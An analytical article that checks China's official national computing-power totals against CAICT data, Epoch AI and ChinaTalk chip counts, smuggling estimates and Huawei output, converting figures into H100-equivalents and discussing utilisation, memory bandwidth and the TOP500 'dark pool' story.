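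In November 2025, CAICT's study of AI centres found that their load still varied widely and that those led by local governments or state-owned platforms had the most room to improve. The study gives no national average. It describes some busy centres, including one in Ningbo with a utilisation rate above 80% and another in the small city of Lichuan that was over 80% full within three months, but CAICT chose these as success stories, so they are weak evidence of typical use.

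Even a busy chip runs well below its peak speed. When thousands of chips train a model together, they spend part of the time waiting for data from one another. CAICT considers it good if a cluster reaches 40 to 50% of its theoretical speed during training. If a centre rented out a third of its chips and its customers ran them at 45% of peak speed, it would deliver about 15% of its peak computing power (0.33 × 0.45).

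The ministry's total measures capacity, so idle chips don't make it false. A one-gigawatt power station still has that capacity on a night when nobody needs the electricity. But it would be a mistake to assume that anyone who needed part of the 230 EFLOPS could have had it.

The shortage of customers also seems to have eased, at least for good chips. In June 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told 中国证券报 (2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that limited supply was holding back the use of its AI services. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because the company could not buy enough GPUs. Tencent can be short of chips while a local government's centre has idle ones if the idle chips are too slow, too scattered or too hard to program. In a January 2026 report on linking the country's computing centres, CAICT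 called computing power scarce worldwide, but listed difficulty in finding, scheduling and using it well among China's practical problems.

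## How do the figures compare with independent estimates?

The known announcements that China ranks second in computing power give no figures for other countries. CAICT has published some such figures for its equipment measure. Its blue book puts the world total at 1,397 EFLOPS in FP32 at the end of 2023, 54% more than a year earlier.

| End of 2023, FP32 | World (EFLOPS) | US share | China share |
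|---|---|---|---|
| General compute | 497 | 36% | 28% |
| Intelligent compute | 875 | 43% | 33% |
| Supercomputing | 25 | 54% | 20% |
| Total | 1,397 | 41% | 31% |

China's second place looks secure. Europe as a whole has a 15% share and Japan 4%, so even if CAICT's total for China were twice the true figure, China would still be level with all of Europe. Secondhand reports also put CAICT's world total at 910 EFLOPS on the infrastructure measure, which would make China's share about 25% (230 ÷ 910).

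The gap between China and the United States is less certain. CAICT's figures for 2020 gave China 52% of the world's intelligent compute and the United States 19%. By 2023 the order had reversed. American companies bought huge numbers of AI chips in 2023, and American export controls had limited China's purchases since October 2022, but changes in the shipment data may also explain part of such a large swing.

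Even the 33% for 2023 may be too high. According to market research in the blue book, China received about 28% of the AI servers shipped that year (330,000 of 1.18 million) but accounted for only 20% of the spending ($9.4 billion of $47 billion). The average server cost about $28,000 in China and $44,000 elsewhere, and cheaper servers usually have fewer or weaker chips. The blue book doesn't specify which average speed CAICT used to convert shipments into computing power. If CAICT used a worldwide average, it would overstate China's share.

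The United States has no official total to compare with China's. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. Estimates that cover both countries therefore come mostly from outside researchers.

### What the outside estimates count

Outside researchers mostly count chips and convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, and uses 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit mode. An A100 comes to about 0.32 H100e and an H20 to 0.15.

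Epoch's estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they measure different things. In its dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% and China about 15% in March 2025, but the dataset lists individual clusters and misses many. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used a version running to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the dataset includes only verified systems.

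China's share is lowest when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch also estimates where chips end up, using customs records and data on Chinese production. By this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share by number of chips is about 18%, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so its average chip is much weaker than the global average.

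The most detailed public count of China's chips is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from 2026. It adds up four sources.

| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
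| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The smuggling estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales.

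Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A companion article in ChinaTalk estimates the total from demand and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e. It estimates that China's AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100e of installed chips, then divides by 20%, the share of all Chinese AI chips it assumes are in operation at any moment. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million, so the match with the chip count is weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure.

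The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The article puts the chips running inference (answering users' requests) at 237,000 H100e. Its training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year adds an average of about 34,000. Dividing the sum of these two figures by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published answer.

### The official total in chips

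At the H100's FP16 speed, the official 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 converts to:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.61 million H100e

ChinaTalk's count without the chips rented abroad is 1.82 million, and the official total is only 11% lower. The comparison mixes 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, but this matters little because the H100 and most of the other chips in the count are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit.

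The two figures are closer than their methods would suggest. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude. It also counts chips sold, including any that have since failed or are not yet installed, whereas the government surveys working data centres. Some operators may hide smuggled chips from those surveys, and excluding smuggled chips lowers ChinaTalk's count to 1.36 million, below the official total.

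Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the official figure is several times too high. The low ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges for chips inside China add up to 1.15 million H100e, and even by that count the official figure would be about 40% too high.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 80 EFLOPS in FP16. The estimate draws on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. Hohhot advertises more than 125 EFLOPS for the whole city, so this one site could account for most of it.

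China's official total is small by world standards. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of leading AI chips was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. China's 1.61 million would be 8% of that, while Google alone owned about 5 million. China's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS converts to about 9.9 million H100e, or half the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### The 2023 figure and China's falling share

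The same test is harder for 2023. The IDC estimate implies about 417 EFLOPS, or 422,000 H100e if it is in FP16. FP16 is more likely than FP32, which would imply at least twice as many chips. The ministry's 70 EFLOPS in FP32 would be about 560 EFLOPS in FP16, or 566,000 H100e, using the inferred conversion factor of eight.

The leading Nvidia chips that China had bought by then fall well short of both. ChinaTalk counts about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. (The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China after the 2022 export controls.) All three types together come to 217,000 H100e, or about 215 EFLOPS.

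Older and weaker chips could easily fill the gap. At eight chips per server, those 435,000 Nvidia chips would take up about 54,000 of the 1.14 million AI servers CAICT counted. To reach the IDC figure, the other servers would need to average about 186 trillion operations per second in FP16, equal to one and a half V100s each. To reach the ministry's figure, they would need to average two and a half V100s each. Both are modest for an AI server. The 2023 total is therefore plausible, but more than half of it probably came from hardware poorly suited to training a large model.

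CAICT's share of a third for 2023 can also fit with Epoch's estimate of about a tenth, because American companies have since added far more chips than China has. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or nearly elevenfold in two years. China's official figure grew only about 2.8 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 (1,590 ÷ 560), which would shrink a 33% share to about 9%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives slower world growth of 2.6 times a year for a more recent period, which would put the share at about 14%.

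### Could China have doubled its total in six months?

China's official figure rose from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025. The increase of 802 EFLOPS equals about 811,000 H100 equivalents, which is a lot for a country that had largely lost legal access to Nvidia's chips. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports itself.

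That left Huawei as the main supplier. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, and treating the rest as the older 910B, the year's output comes to about 552,000 H100e. A rough estimate of the supply for the half-year is:

| Source | July–December 2025 (H100e) | Assumption |
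|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 276,000 | Half of the year's output |
| Smuggling | 156,000–240,000 | Half of the ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates for the year |
| Other Chinese chip designers | 102,000 | Half of all the chips ChinaTalk counts from them |
| Total | 534,000–618,000 | |

This leaves between 193,000 and 277,000 H100e of the increase unexplained. If Huawei shipped two-thirds of its output in the second half of the year, the supply would be at most 710,000 H100e, still about 100,000 short of the increase. The estimate also generously assumes that operators reported all their smuggled chips.

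Late installation could account for some of the difference. China had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, or 224,000 H100 equivalents, and some of the last deliveries probably went into service after June.

Wider reporting is the other likely cause, and the mid-year figure supports it. Subtracting the half-year's supply from ChinaTalk's 1.82 million leaves about 1.2 to 1.3 million H100e in China at the end of June 2025, while the official 788 EFLOPS equals only 797,000. The government seems not to have counted a third or more of the country's chips by June, and then to have added many of them by December. If so, real growth in those six months was substantial but well short of a doubling.

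### The "dark pool" story

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post, in an article republished by The Star, compared China's official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for March with the computing power of the country's machines on the TOP500 list. The official figure was more than 6,000 times larger, though the newspaper acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable. It also quoted unnamed experts on a possible "dark pool" of hidden computing power.

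The TOP500 ranks individual supercomputers by their measured speed in solving one large set of equations in FP64, while the official figure is the theoretical peak FP16 speed of AI hardware across the whole country. Most of that hardware would never be entered in a supercomputer ranking. China had also stopped submitting its most advanced machines, according to Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list.

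The article estimates that the 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS in FP64, the number format the TOP500 uses. Even this conversion rate looks high for some chips. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second in FP16 but only about 1 trillion in FP64, because Nvidia built it for AI and not for scientific simulation.

The ratio of 6,000 also depends heavily on what China chooses to disclose. It implies that China's listed machines had a combined speed of about 0.31 EFLOPS. One new entry of 1 EFLOPS would cut the ratio to about 1,400, even if the country's computing power stayed the same. The TOP500 listed a new Chinese system, LineShine, in June 2026, so the comparison from April is out of date. The listing adds information about China's supercomputers but is almost no help in checking the national AI total.

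### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed is the best common measure available, but two countries with the same H100e total could have very different abilities, partly because their chips' memory speeds may differ. To answer a user, a chip has to fetch billions of stored values and do only a little arithmetic with each, so it often waits for data from memory. Huawei's 910C can fetch 3.2 terabytes per second and Nvidia's Blackwell chips can fetch 8, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

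Fast memory can also make a chip better than its H100e value suggests. The H20 has a low peak speed but fast memory, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than the H100 at answering users' queries. The H100e total therefore probably understates the value of China's H20s for running chatbots.

Connections between chips matter too, mainly in training, because data moves more slowly between chips than within them. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, the chips' memory can deliver a combined 64 terabytes per second, but the links between them carry only 14.4. A developer who replaces one strong chip with several weak ones has to move more data over these slower links, and beyond some point adding chips barely helps.

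Software is harder to measure. Developers have written and tuned much of the world's AI software for Nvidia chips, and making it run well on other chips takes work. Chinese-made chips make up half of ChinaTalk's count inside China, and ChinaTalk doubts that they all deliver their advertised speed.

China's chips are also spread over many sites. One of the larger sites, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, has about 123,000 H100e and may serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That would put Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million H100e, more than half of the 2.2 million implied by China's official total for June 2026.
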